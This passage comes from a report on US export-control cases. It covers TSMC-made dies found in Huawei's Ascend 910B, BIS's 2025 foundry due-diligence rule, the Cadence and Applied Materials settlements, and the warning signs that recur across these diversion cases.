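If the accusations against the three employees are true, better customer checks might not have been enough. A reseller that invents an end user has to convince someone at the supplier, and an employee who wants the sale can coach the reseller or vouch for it. A supplier can reduce that risk by having someone outside the sales team contact the end user and by recording which employee introduced each new reseller. The compliance team could then investigate if several doubtful resellers came through the same employee, a pattern that no single customer's file would show.

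## TSMC and the chips made for Huawei through another customer

The firms in the earlier cases sold Nvidia's chips, and buyers lied about who would use them. TSMC makes chips to its customers' designs, so a customer can also lie about what the chip is.

A company that designs chips but has no factory sends TSMC a layout file. TSMC prints the layout many times on a silicon wafer 30 centimetres across, and each copy is a die, the bare piece of silicon that does the computing. TSMC or another firm hired by the designer then packages the die by mounting it on a base, often beside other dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that large AI processors need.

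In the second case TSMC never handles the finished processor. The designer can pass its dies to another company, which then gets the hardest-to-make part of an AI processor without appearing among TSMC's customers. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics group, had a strong reason to want such an arrangement. It has been on the Entity List since 2019, and since 2020 US rules have barred TSMC from making chips for it without a licence.

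### The die in Huawei's processor

The Ascend 910B is one of Huawei's main AI processors. Until autumn 2024, most observers thought SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had made the processor's computing die. TechInsights (2025), a Canadian research firm that takes chips apart, confirms that it analysed the processor's package and dies in 2024. The firm found a die that TSMC had made, according to *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal.

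The die matched one that TSMC was making for Sophgo, a chip designer in Xiamen, China, that was not on the Entity List. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in October. Sophgo responded on its website that it had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly, according to Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020 and had itself contacted the US Commerce Department. Huawei told Bloomberg that the 910B did not exist, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*.

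TSMC's statement is about whom it sold to, so it can be true even if Huawei ended up with the dies. Sophgo's denial is harder to reconcile with the match. Sophgo could support its denial by showing which of its own products used the dies.

In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any AI chips made with its 7-nanometre generation of manufacturing technology or a newer one. The United States put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. The House Select Committee on China (2026) calls Sophgo a "front company" for Huawei, but no court has ruled on that.

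### Nearly three million dies

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Huawei received more than 2.9 million of these dies. TrendForce's *TSMC Could Face $1B+ Penalty in U.S. Probe* (2025) cites an estimate of nearly 3 million from the Reuters report. Taiwan News identifies the expert behind that estimate as Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation. The two estimates may rely on some of the same evidence, so their agreement is not strong confirmation.

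The House committee, citing SemiAnalysis, values the wafers at roughly $500 million. A rough calculation suggests that this is consistent with 2.9 million dies. The 910B's computing die measures about 665 square millimetres, so about 80 fit on a wafer. If a 7-nanometre wafer costs $10,000, then $500 million buys 50,000 wafers, enough for 4 million dies. About 72 per cent of them would have to work to give 2.9 million, which is plausible for a large die on a mature process.

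This would be a much larger leak than any of the server cases. A 910B has one of these dies and is usually rated at about 320 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,100, a third of an H200's. Measured by TPP, 2.9 million dies have more combined processing performance than 900,000 H200s, although the H200 has much faster memory. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 of the newer 910C, which has two dies. Those processors need somewhat over 2 million dies, so TSMC's production alone could have supplied both years' shipments.

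### An investigation without an outcome

In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more to settle a Commerce Department investigation. The report, carried by Claims Journal (2025), relied on two unnamed sources. A civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transactions, so the $1 billion figure may just be the legal maximum for transactions worth $500 million. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate paid a $300 million penalty for shipping $1.1 billion worth of drives to Huawei. At the same ratio TSMC would pay about $136 million, though officials would presumably treat AI dies as more serious than disk drives.

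Cao (2025), in *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation*, noted that it was unclear in April 2025 how or when the matter would end. In August 2026 the House Select Committee on China still called the penalty "potential", and neither the department nor TSMC had announced a settlement by early December.

TSMC could owe a penalty even if Sophgo fooled it completely. The 910B's TPP is slightly above 4,800, the level at which a chip needed a licence for export to China. If the dies count as chips of that class, TSMC needed a licence to send them to Sophgo, whoever used them afterwards. BIS might not have to prove what TSMC knew in order to impose a civil penalty, though that knowledge would affect the penalty's size.

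### What TSMC could see

A server maker that sells to a reseller gets a name, an address and a signed form from the reseller. TSMC had these too, but it also knew a great deal about the product. Sophgo could not falsify most of that information because TSMC was making the dies itself.

| What TSMC held | What it could compare it with | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Die of about 665 square millimetres | Sophgo's stated business | Much larger than most video chips |
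| Transistor count | BIS's warning level of 50 billion | Possibly just below it |
| Layout file | The Ascend 910, which TSMC once made for Huawei | Disputed |
| Orders for millions of dies | Sophgo's known products and customers | Very hard to explain |

heise's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators* describes Sophgo as a designer of AI chips for particular tasks, such as video analysis, and of general processors. An order for an AI chip was therefore in character. The size of the die was less so, because a chip that analyses camera footage rarely needs to be nearly as big as a processor for training large AI models. But companies do move into new markets, and a reviewer who saw only the first order might reasonably have accepted that explanation.

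Sophgo's connections would also have reassured a reviewer. The head of Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining machines, reportedly co-founded Sophgo, and heise notes that Bitmain depends on TSMC's advanced processes. Helping Huawei would have put Bitmain's chip supply at risk.

TSMC could have applied BIS's transistor-count test correctly and found nothing wrong. From late 2023, BIS told chipmakers to treat a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM as a red flag. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC makes on a similar process, has about 66 million transistors per square millimetre. At that density, a 665-square-millimetre die would have about 44 billion transistors, which is below the threshold.

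Whether TSMC should have recognised the design is unclear. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reports that Sophgo's chip closely resembled the Ascend 910. But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, written when people still thought SMIC made the 910B, describes photographs showing significant differences between the 910B and the original 910, including fewer cores in the 910B. TSMC also may not have been free to examine the design closely. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that contracts can forbid a chipmaker from analysing a customer's confidential design file, and that a chip's performance is hard to judge from the file anyway.

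The teardown and the US response strongly suggest that Huawei could have had so complex a design made at TSMC through an intermediary without TSMC recognising it. Tom's Hardware argued when the story broke that this was impossible. Its argument assumes that TSMC would have had to recognise the whole processor, with its memory and several dies, but Sophgo needed to order only the computing die.

The volume of the orders is the hardest fact to excuse. Nvidia shipped fewer than 4 million data-centre processors in all of 2023. Sophgo, which had no visible share of that market, ordered enough dies over about two years to make 2.9 million of them. TSMC could have asked what the product was called, who was buying it and who was supplying the memory. A company really selling on that scale could have named its customers, and TSMC could have bought its products and opened them.

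So comparing the product with the buyer would probably have raised suspicion, but only once the orders had grown well beyond a trial run. Someone at TSMC would also have needed to be responsible for making that comparison. Half a billion dollars was about 0.3 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2023 and 2024, too little to attract much attention from senior managers. On the public evidence, TSMC looks more careless than complicit, but its correspondence with Sophgo is not public, and it may have asked these questions and received convincing lies.

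Server makers can use the same kind of check with less information, and Lenovo could have used it on Hao Global's order for baseboards.

### The January 2025 rule for chipmakers

BIS published new due diligence rules for contract chipmakers and packaging firms on 16 January 2025 and required compliance from the end of that month. It had concluded that its earlier red flags left chipmakers too dependent on what customers told them. The new rules therefore start from facts the manufacturers can verify, such as the process used to make the chip.

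If a contract chipmaker or packaging firm wants to export a logic chip (one that computes, as opposed to storing data) made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or anything newer, it must presume that the chip is a restricted data-centre chip. It then needs a licence wherever the chip is going, unless it can overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

- **The designer has a recognised status.** BIS named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm. It also let chipmakers treat designers from Taiwan and a group of mostly allied countries as "authorised", if they had no parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo and agreed to supply information for reports to BIS.
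- **The chipmaker packages the chip itself**, outside those embargoed countries and Macau, and attests that the finished package is below a transistor limit.
- **One of 24 approved packaging firms** packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

The limit is 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, it rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The manufacturer calculates the total by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, instead of counting actual transistors, so it doesn't rely on the designer's claims.

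TSMC's 7-nanometre process can fit about 91 million transistors into a square millimetre. Multiplying that density by the area of the 910B die gives about 60 billion transistors, twice the rule's limit, though the real count is probably under 50 billion. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have become an approved or authorised designer. If the rule had existed in 2023, TSMC would have had to apply for a licence before delivering any of the dies to Sophgo, and Sophgo could not have avoided that by understating the chip's performance.

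The limit applies to the finished package because a customer could otherwise order dies that each fall below the limit and have another firm combine them. For the same reason, BIS accepts attestations only from the chipmaker or from packaging firms it has vetted.

Chipmakers must send BIS a report every quarter on the restricted chips they make for authorised designers. The report gives each designer's name and address, the products and the quantities sold. It also includes a vetting form covering the designer's legitimacy and the other parties to the sale. One question is whether anyone appears to be overpaying. An unresolved "yes" is a red flag. Chipmakers don't have to report on approved designers because the government has already vetted them.

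### Doubt about the rule, then a tighter one

The worldwide licence requirement behind the presumption first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS evidently thought the requirement survived its May 2025 announcement that it would not enforce that rule, though a chipmaker could have argued otherwise. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), issued in April, postponed the date after which designers must apply for approval to have authorised status. That date moved from 13 April to 31 December 2026, after which an applicant can keep the status for only 180 days.

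Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee, asked BIS in August to clear up the ambiguity. He wrote that, as far as the committee knew, TSMC and other chipmakers had followed the rule throughout. He was concerned that one of them might stop following it, or later use the ambiguity as a defence.

In its November 2026 rule on remote access, the Bureau of Industry and Security kept the presumption for chipmakers and gave designers in places where AI chips need a licence fewer ways to overcome it. According to Morrison Foerster, the location of a designer's ultimate parent company can also determine which ways remain.

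According to *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times and based on two unnamed people, TSMC immediately halted affected Chinese orders on 16-nanometre and newer processes unless the customer obtained a US licence. Before then, TSMC could measure certain Chinese designs itself and decide that they fell outside the controls. Those customers must now generally use 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging.

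TSMC has also told its staff to look more closely at customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries in other countries. A server maker should check much the same things about a reseller.

### Arguments over the rule

The best argument for the rule is that it relies less on the customer's honesty. BIS also argues that it is cheap to run, because the few factories that can make these chips can report on a much larger number of designers. Most of those factories' revenue comes from customers in countries whose designers could qualify as authorised, so BIS expected most business to continue without licences.

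Moolenaar called the rule "indispensable" to keeping the US lead in AI. The 2025 version may have left a gap. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November 2026, though Reuters could not verify how those orders worked.

The main objection is that the rule covers too many harmless chips. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, points out that the 16- and 14-nanometre processes are a decade old and that the new controls threaten chips for phones, televisions and cars. BIS's formula supports this complaint. A 16-nanometre process fits about 29 million transistors into a square millimetre, so even the largest die a factory can normally print would have only about 25 billion, below the limit. A Chinese television chip could once have passed on that basis, but the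 November rule has restricted that option.

Manufacturers outside Taiwan also expect to lose business. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (이, 2026) reported concern for Samsung's contract chipmaking business and for Korean packaging firms, which had used the approved-packager route to process orders from designers in third countries quickly. BIS narrowed that route to stop Chinese companies from ordering through shell companies, but the change also slows genuine designers in those countries. Small designers have a further problem because the approved list is mostly large, established companies, and a start-up has little compliance history to show.

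TSMC has said publicly only that it will comply. Chinese designers that lose access to TSMC's factories may take their orders to SMIC, which would give SMIC more money and experience. However, SMIC has struggled to make advanced chips in large numbers.

BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. BIS could address much of the objection about old processes by exempting packages that contain a single 16- or 14-nanometre die and no HBM. Those chips are too weak to replace the dies Huawei obtained, and the chipmaker can verify the process and die size without asking the customer.

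## Cadence and Applied Materials

The California companies Cadence Design Systems and Applied Materials come before TSMC in the supply chain, and both have settled with US authorities over sales to Chinese customers on the Entity List. Cadence sells electronic design automation (EDA) tools, the software and test hardware that chip designers use to lay out a chip and simulate it before it is made. Applied Materials is one of the largest makers of chipmaking machines such as ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into a silicon wafer to change how it conducts electricity.

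Neither case involves AI chips. The goods were less tightly controlled than AI chips and needed a licence mainly because of who was buying them. The reasoning still applies to AI chip sellers because the same regulations govern both trades, with the same definition of knowledge and the same duty to find out who the end user is. The facts are better established than in most of the AI chip cases, because Cadence pleaded guilty and both companies admitted the conduct BIS described.

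### A university under another name

The National University of Defense Technology in Changsha answers to China's Central Military Commission. The United States put it on the Entity List on 18 February 2015 for using American components in its TianHe supercomputers, which US officials believe support simulations of nuclear explosions. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025) with Cadence, the company's Shanghai subsidiary kept supplying the university, under the university's alias Central South CAD Center (CSCC), for more than five years. The 56 unlawful exports were worth about $45.3 million.

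The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* shows that 22 of the 56 exports were loans of hardware, worth $9.9 million. A loan counts as an export, so a server maker that lends a customer machines to try out has to check that customer as carefully as it would check a buyer.

CSCC had been a Cadence customer since 2002, so Cadence did not invent the name to get around the listing. Cadence's database gave CSCC's address as 54 Beiya Road, which does not exist, but 54 Deya Road is on the university's campus. Software that compared customers' names with the Entity List would not have flagged CSCC before June 2022, when BIS added it. The evidence linking CSCC to the university was in Cadence's own files and known to its staff.

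| Who | What they could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Sales staff in China | University professors received and signed CSCC's paperwork | Kept selling, and some hid the link |
| Technicians | The hardware stood on a "military based campus" | Installed and repaired it |
| Finance staff | CSCC had no published accounts and no entry in credit databases | Extended credit because of its payment history |
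| Vice-president for Asia-Pacific | CSCC designed chips for TianHe | Pressed for more sales |
| Export control officer | The university was on the Entity List | Emailed colleagues about it the same day |

Some sales staff clearly understood the problem. In May 2015 the head of sales in China told colleagues to write "CSCC" in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". The following January an account executive told a professor that Cadence could keep using the CSCC name, or any other. In October 2019 a sales director had a colleague recall a weekly report that linked CSCC to the Chinese army and resend it without the reference.

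The account executive also had a financial reason to keep quiet. Commissions that may have come from CSCC sales made up almost half of that employee's pay in 2020. Such commissions made up under 1.5 per cent of pay for three more senior colleagues, so they explain those colleagues' conduct less well.

The finance staff had no need to hide anything, and their part in the case is probably the most useful for AI chip sellers. In April 2020 a credit manager called CSCC "an interesting internet phenomena" because he or she could find almost nothing about it online in English or Chinese. The question at the time was whether CSCC would pay. It had paid before, so the sales continued, and Cadence exported another $15.6 million of goods to it. BIS now lists little or no online presence as a red flag for AI chip buyers, but the person who notices it may work in credit control and not know that it matters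 for exports.

Until 2020 Cadence had one export control officer for the whole company. The officer trained the sales staff in China to report customers with military links or addresses at forbidden destinations. In January 2019 Cadence asked CSCC for a letter confirming that no prohibited end user was involved. But for five years nobody in compliance seems to have searched the customer database for the university's email addresses, which would have revealed CSCC's link to the university in minutes.

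### When the controls reacted

In 2020, BIS tightened its rules on military end users, which led Cadence's compliance staff to review the company's Chinese customers. They found no public record that CSCC existed, but they did find the university email addresses and the records of hardware installed on the university's campus. Cadence ended the relationship on 10 September 2020. The review was quick and effective, but Cadence could have done it in 2015.

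Cadence's next step was in some ways worse, because people at headquarters now knew. In early October the head of CSCC complained to a senior executive about the suspension and wrote that CSCC was "effectively" Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that supplied processors for TianHe. Cadence then agreed to transfer CSCC's contracts to Phytium.

Cadence did confirm that Phytium was a separate legal company, obtain addresses that were not the university's, and have Phytium sign a certificate promising not to support military products. But a deputy general counsel wrote of CSCC and Phytium that "we also know they are related". Cadence transferred software and design technology between November 2020 and February 2021.

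The checks covered whether Phytium was an acceptable customer, but not whether the goods were already involved in a violation. The EAR forbid anyone to transfer or service an item knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it, so an acceptable new owner would not have solved the problem. An AI server maker could easily make the same mistake. If it learns that a reseller's machines have gone to a forbidden buyer, moving the service contract to another company does not make it legal to keep servicing them.

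BIS sent Cadence a subpoena in February 2021. Cadence put Phytium on hold on 31 March, eight days before Phytium's own listing took effect and before transferring any of the hardware. Both agencies attribute the hold to an internal compliance review, but by then Cadence also knew that investigators were asking questions.

The BIS order includes three further violations that appear to have been unintentional. Gaps in Cadence's systems let Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and the Russian company Mikron download software after they were on the Entity List. Most of the software was useless to them because Cadence had not issued the licence keys. Sellers that also supply software, as Nvidia and the server makers all do, therefore need to block a listed customer's downloads as well as its orders.

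### What Cadence paid

Cadence's payments to the two agencies overlap, which is why reports give different totals.

| Part of the resolution | Amount before credits |
|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $72.5 million |
| Forfeiture of the value of the goods | $45.3 million |
| BIS civil penalty | $95.3 million |
| Sum | $213.1 million |
| Credits each agency gave for payments to the other | −$72.5 million |
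| Total payable | $140.6 million |

Prosecutors started from the maximum fine, twice the $45.3 million gain, and took off 20 per cent, or $18.1 million, because Cadence cooperated and repaired its compliance programme. The credits between the agencies exactly equal the criminal fine, so Cadence's total equals the forfeiture plus the BIS penalty. The agencies may have agreed on that total first and fitted the credits to it. If so, the discount may have saved Cadence much less than $18.1 million, or nothing.

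BIS's own penalty was slightly more than twice the value of the 56 exports. It was probably not far below the legal limit, though the order does not give a value for all 61 violations covered. Hughes Hubbard's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action* (2025) calls it the largest stand-alone BIS penalty against a company in more than two years.

### Applied Materials' Korean route

Applied Materials built its ion implanters in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and had sold machines to SMIC since it was founded in 2000. In spring 2020, Applied's trade compliance group expected new limits on military customers and began to plan what it called a "dual-build" process. The company would build part of each machine in Gloucester and send it with the remaining parts to a subsidiary in South Korea. The subsidiary would finish and test the machine, then ship it to China.

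On 25 September 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent Applied Materials an "is informed" letter saying that it needed a licence to supply SMIC with certain goods, including this equipment. The next day a manager told employees that they needed to "go into hyper drive" on Korea. SMIC joined the Entity List that December. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, the company made 54 unlicensed shipments from Korea between March 2021 and June 2022 and attempted two more. The equipment was worth $126,250,150 in all.

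Applied Materials had also applied for licences to ship implanters directly from Gloucester. It went ahead with the Korean route while it waited, because it feared foreign competitors would take SMIC's business. Its implanter sales to SMIC were worth $112 million to $150 million a year, and it estimated that losing SMIC altogether would cost it more than $1 billion a year.

### The test from the wrong rulebook

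The compliance group believed that work done in Korea could turn the machines into Korean products. It relied on "substantial transformation", a customs concept for deciding a product's country of origin. A separate rule often exempts foreign-made goods from the EAR when controlled American content makes up no more than 25 per cent of their value, so the machines might have been exempt if they counted as foreign-made.

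BIS rejected the first step, so the percentage did not matter. The term "substantial transformation" does not appear in the EAR. The Gloucester plant had started building each machine after an order from SMIC, and had supplied nearly all the parts needed to finish it, including foreign ones. Assembling and testing American parts in Korea did not create a foreign product. The group had given great weight to the hours of labour in Korea, which BIS says are irrelevant to both questions.

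Some details make the company's theory look weak even on its own terms. Certain modules did not change in Korea and only sat in storage. Applied Materials also kept shipping implanting equipment to all its other customers from Gloucester, where it was expanding production. It built the Korean process for one customer that it could no longer supply directly.

The export compliance system correctly blocked shipments to SMIC, but staff manually overrode the block whenever a shipment met the criteria on their checklist. Each release would have left a record with a reason attached, so a reviewer who sampled the files could have concluded that the programme was working well. To find the error, the reviewer would have had to check whether the checklist had a basis in the EAR.

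A server maker that did final assembly in Malaysia might be tempted by the same theory. The theory would be even weaker for AI chips, because the EAR also cover many advanced chips made entirely abroad. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026) describes supply-chain routing as one of BIS's areas of focus.

### Twice the value of the goods

Applied Materials agreed to pay $252,500,300, exactly twice the value of the equipment. The legal limit is twice a shipment's value or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. The fixed sum is greater only for shipments worth less than about $187,000, and these averaged more than $2 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) confirms that the penalty was the statutory maximum. It was also the second-highest BIS has ever imposed, after Seagate's.

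If the company had disclosed the violations itself, BIS would have started from a penalty of at most half the legal maximum, or about $126 million. The order does not mention a disclosure or credit for cooperation, and the maximum penalty suggests that neither reduced the amount.

### The two cases side by side

| | Cadence | Applied Materials |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Guilty plea and civil settlement | Civil settlement only |
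| Total payment | $140.6 million | $252.5 million |
| Payment compared with value of goods | 3.1 times | 2 times |
| Knowledge | Admitted wilful violations | Knew the customer, misread the law |
| Self-disclosure | No | None mentioned |
| Cooperation | Partial credit | None mentioned |
| Outside monitor | No | No |
| Internal audit reports due | March 2027 and March 2028 | July 2027 and July 2028 |

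The difference in knowledge probably explains why only Cadence has a criminal conviction. Its sales staff knew that the university was on the Entity List and disguised the customer's name. Applied Materials also knew who its customer was, but it did not hide this from its compliance staff, who had approved the route. Applied Materials (2026) attributed the violations to a "misunderstanding" of the regulations and announced that the Justice Department and the SEC had closed their investigations without action. Prosecutors would have had to show that the company acted wilfully, and the company's written but mistaken legal theory would have made that hard. BIS did not need to prove any state of mind for its charges.

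The Cadence plea also bears on whose knowledge counts as the company's, which the EAR leave unclear. Employees in China hid the truth from compliance staff, yet Cadence accepted that it had acted wilfully through its subsidiary. No court tested the point because the company agreed to it, but a server maker's defence that only its Taiwan office knew is unlikely to succeed.

Prosecutors gave Cadence cooperation credit for pointing out damaging documents, presenting the findings of its own investigation and bringing an employee from abroad to the United States for an interview. It lost some credit because it did not do enough to obtain certain employees' communications or arrange interviews with some staff in China. Chinese law, which restricts what companies may give foreign investigators, may have contributed to the difficulty. AI chip sellers with sales offices in China would face the same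 problem, which is easier to solve by keeping business messages on company systems than by collecting them from personal phones years later.

Individuals have faced fewer visible consequences than their employers. Cadence dismissed the sales director in February 2021, but it kept the account executive until September 2024, four years after it found the problem and ten months after a grand jury subpoena. The settlement papers record no discipline of the vice-president for Asia-Pacific. At Applied Materials, the compliance employees and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer work there, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which does not say whether the company dismissed them. Cadence's plea agreement leaves prosecutors free to charge individuals.

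### The audits

BIS ordered each company to carry out two internal audits, each covering a year, and to send BIS the results. Cadence's audits must cover all its exports subject to the EAR and how well headquarters oversees the Chinese subsidiary. Applied Materials' audits are narrower and cover chipmaking equipment sent to China or moved within it. If an audit finds a possible violation, the company must give BIS the relevant documents.

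Applied Materials has more to lose if it ignores the order. BIS imposed a three-year ban on its exports but suspended the ban as long as the company pays the fine and submits its audits on time. The company earned about 90 per cent of its revenue abroad, so losing its export privileges would be far worse than the fine. The suspension doesn't depend on what the audits find, so the company could report serious weaknesses on time and still avoid the ban, which at least removes one reason to hide them.

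Cadence is also on probation for three years and must report to prosecutors every year on its compliance programme. At the end of that period, its chief executive or another authorised officer must certify that the programme meets the agreed standard, and a false certificate could be a crime. The reports are confidential, so outsiders will probably not learn whether the changes to the programme worked unless something goes wrong again.

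### Which parts of a programme earned credit

Cadence received the clearest credit for repairing its compliance program. From 2020 it hired experienced compliance staff, made its training more formal and improved the screening of its customers and databases. The U.S. Department of Justice counted these changes towards the 20 per cent discount and gave them as one reason for not imposing an outside monitor. Avoiding a monitor may have been worth more to Cadence than the discount, which may have changed the total little, because monitors are expensive and see a company's business from the inside.

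Having a compliance programme at the time of the offence seems to have earned much less credit. BIS wrote that Applied Materials maintained a programme "tailored to its risk profile" and noted that the company had applied for more than 1,100 licences, but still imposed the maximum penalty. The programme may have helped indirectly by making the company's mistake look honest to prosecutors, but neither the Justice Department nor the company has given that as the reason for closing the criminal investigation.

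Training can count against a seller. Cadence's plea agreement cites the company's training as evidence that its sales staff knew the rules. Cadence asked CSCC for a letter of assurance, but it also needed to ask its own technicians, who knew where the hardware was. Training is still useful, but staff who can recognise a red flag also need a compliance department with time to deal with it.

Failing to disclose the problem was probably Cadence's most expensive omission. It found the problem in September 2020 and received the subpoena in February 2021, so it had about five months to go to the authorities first. Instead, it spent part of that time transferring software to Phytium. Prompt disclosure would have halved the starting point for BIS's penalty and might have avoided a conviction.

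The cheapest improvement these cases suggest for an AI chip seller is to let compliance staff search the service, credit and customer records that other departments already keep. Hughes Hubbard concludes more broadly that risk assessments should be "dynamic and holistic". A seller should also get an outside legal opinion before adopting a new route mainly to avoid needing a licence.

### Were the penalties too small, or the rules unclear?

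There is a good argument that penalties of this kind are too small. Applied Materials' penalty was about 1 per cent of its revenue in its 2022 financial year, or less than four days' sales, and came more than three years after the last shipment. The legal limit depends on the value of the goods shipped illegally, but a seller may be trying to protect all of its business with the customer, which can be worth much more. Applied Materials thought SMIC's whole business was worth over $1 billion a year. If a company believes it will lose such a customer by refusing one order, a penalty of twice the order's value may look tolerable.

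The risk of being caught matters too. Suppose a seller's profit on a forbidden sale is 40 per cent of the sale price, and the penalty if caught is twice the sale price. The expected penalty exceeds the profit only if the chance of being caught is above 20 per cent. A seller that expects a reseller in a third country to hide where the products end up might well estimate a lower chance than that.

The fine is only part of the penalty. Cadence was also convicted and lost the full value of the goods, and Applied Materials could lose its right to export. Executives may also care more about their own jobs than about a fine that shareholders pay. These are real deterrents, but BIS would be reluctant to bar a company from exporting when its machines are in chip factories worldwide, and the company knows that. More frequent checks would probably deter more than a higher limit on fines, because they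 would raise the chance of being caught as well as the expected penalty.

The complaint that the rules were unclear has some merit in Applied Materials' case. BIS took several pages to explain why the machines were still American. Its explanation also relied on "little or no" content having come from outside the United States, but BIS did not say how much would have changed the result. A company that bought half its parts in Korea could not tell from this order whether its machines would still count as American.

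Applied Materials was far from that line, however, and could easily have asked BIS whether the Korean route was lawful. It was in regular contact with the agency, having filed more than 100 licence applications concerning SMIC and its subsidiaries between 2020 and 2022. The order does not record that it ever asked. With a warning letter about this customer on file, a careful company would have asked before the first machine left Korea.

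Cadence can hardly blame the rules, because its staff knew that the university was on the list, and some of them were careful about which name they used for it.

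## What the cases have in common and how strong the warning signs are

In almost every case, the seller could see a warning sign months or years before the sales stopped. The table gives the earliest sign in each case and the time from that sign until sales stopped or charges were filed.

| Case | Earliest visible sign | Who could see it | Time until sales stopped or charges came | Status of the diversion |
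|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro goods in Russia | Summer 2022: an exporter shares its chief executive with a Moscow distributor | Supermicro, if it supplied the exporter | No charges; two years until a short seller reported it | Alleged, with strong support from customs data |
| Supermicro and Company-1 | Mid-2024: $99.7 million of orders in a quarter | Sales and compliance staff | 21 months, until charges | A broker has pleaded guilty; the co-founder has pleaded not guilty |
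| Nvidia and Megaspeed | Mid-2024: a start-up with a Chinese former parent commits to $2 billion | Nvidia | 12 or 16 months, until Nvidia's block | Alleged; Megaspeed denies breaking any law |
| Hao Global | October 2024: a long-dormant firm orders $10.8 million of chips | Lenovo | 12 months, until the guilty plea | Admitted |
| Earthmade | January 2024: a small reseller orders 27 AI servers | The manufacturer | Over two and a half years, until the arrest | Alleged |
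| Singapore fraud case | 2023: a buyer names an end user called Luxuriate Your Life | The supplier | One to two years, until charges | Fraud alleged; final destination unknown |
| TSMC and Sophgo | Orders outgrow Sophgo's known business | TSMC | Up to two years, until TSMC stopped supplying | No charges; a teardown found the die in Huawei's processor |
| Cadence | May 2015: a sales chief tells staff to disguise the customer's name | Sales staff in China | Over five years, until Cadence ended the sales | Admitted |
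| Applied Materials | September 2020: BIS sends a warning letter about SMIC | Managers and compliance staff | 21 months, until the last shipment | Admitted |

No contested trial has proved diversion in any of these cases. "Admitted" means the company or its owner pleaded guilty or accepted the facts in a settlement.

The delays overstate how slow some sellers were, because the earliest sign was often weak, as with Company-1 in mid-2024. Cadence and Applied Materials have less excuse, since some of their staff knew from the beginning who the customer was.

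### Which signs recur

The most common warning sign is an order that is too large for the buyer, given what the seller knew about it. Company-1, Megaspeed, Hao Global and Sophgo all placed such orders.

False end users are about as common. Hsu admitted inventing his, and prosecutors allege the same in the Company-1, Earthmade and Singapore cases. But nobody can tell from the form alone that a name is false, so somebody has to contact the company to find out.

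A customer's newness is a less reliable warning sign. Megaspeed was new and Hao Global had been dormant for a decade, but Cadence had supplied its forbidden customer since 2002 and Applied Materials had supplied SMIC since 2000. Staff may ask fewer questions about an old account, as Cadence's credit department did.

Several sellers had conflicts of interest. Supermicro's finance chief also ran compliance, Nvidia's chief executive had a relationship with the head of a major customer, and a Cadence account executive may have earned almost half of a year's pay from the forbidden account. Staff who wanted the sale worked around the compliance team at Cadence and, prosecutors allege, at Supermicro. At Applied Materials, compliance staff designed the unlawful route, so giving them more authority would not have helped.

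Only Supermicro had an earlier export conviction, and it came about 18 years before Company-1's first large orders, so it is weak evidence about the later sales. A reviewer also can't tell from organisational faults which order to stop, and outsiders rarely learn of these faults before a case becomes public.

Refused and staged inspections each appear in one case. Megaspeed would not let Nvidia's staff open crates, and prosecutors allege that the Supermicro defendants staged two inspections of Company-1's servers. These signs may be rare mainly because sellers seldom inspected anything. An inspection also does not always stop a sale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites a press report that a broker's $120 million order triggered a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff, but Epoch AI still lists the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly smuggled.

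Other evidence was visible outside any seller's files. Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren point out in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that Malaysia's imports of AI processors had risen by more than 3,000 per cent in a year. Some of that increase came from real data centres. Records from inside China are harder to attribute to legitimate trade. According to Asia Times, Reuters found procurement records showing that four Chinese universities had bought Supermicro servers with restricted chips, although it was unclear how the machines had reached them. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, combined Chinese government records with Southeast Asian trade data and identified direct purchases by universities as one of three likely pathways. These records are good evidence that chips are reaching China despite the controls, but weaker evidence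 of which seller let them through.

### Why the cases cannot show how well a sign predicts diversion

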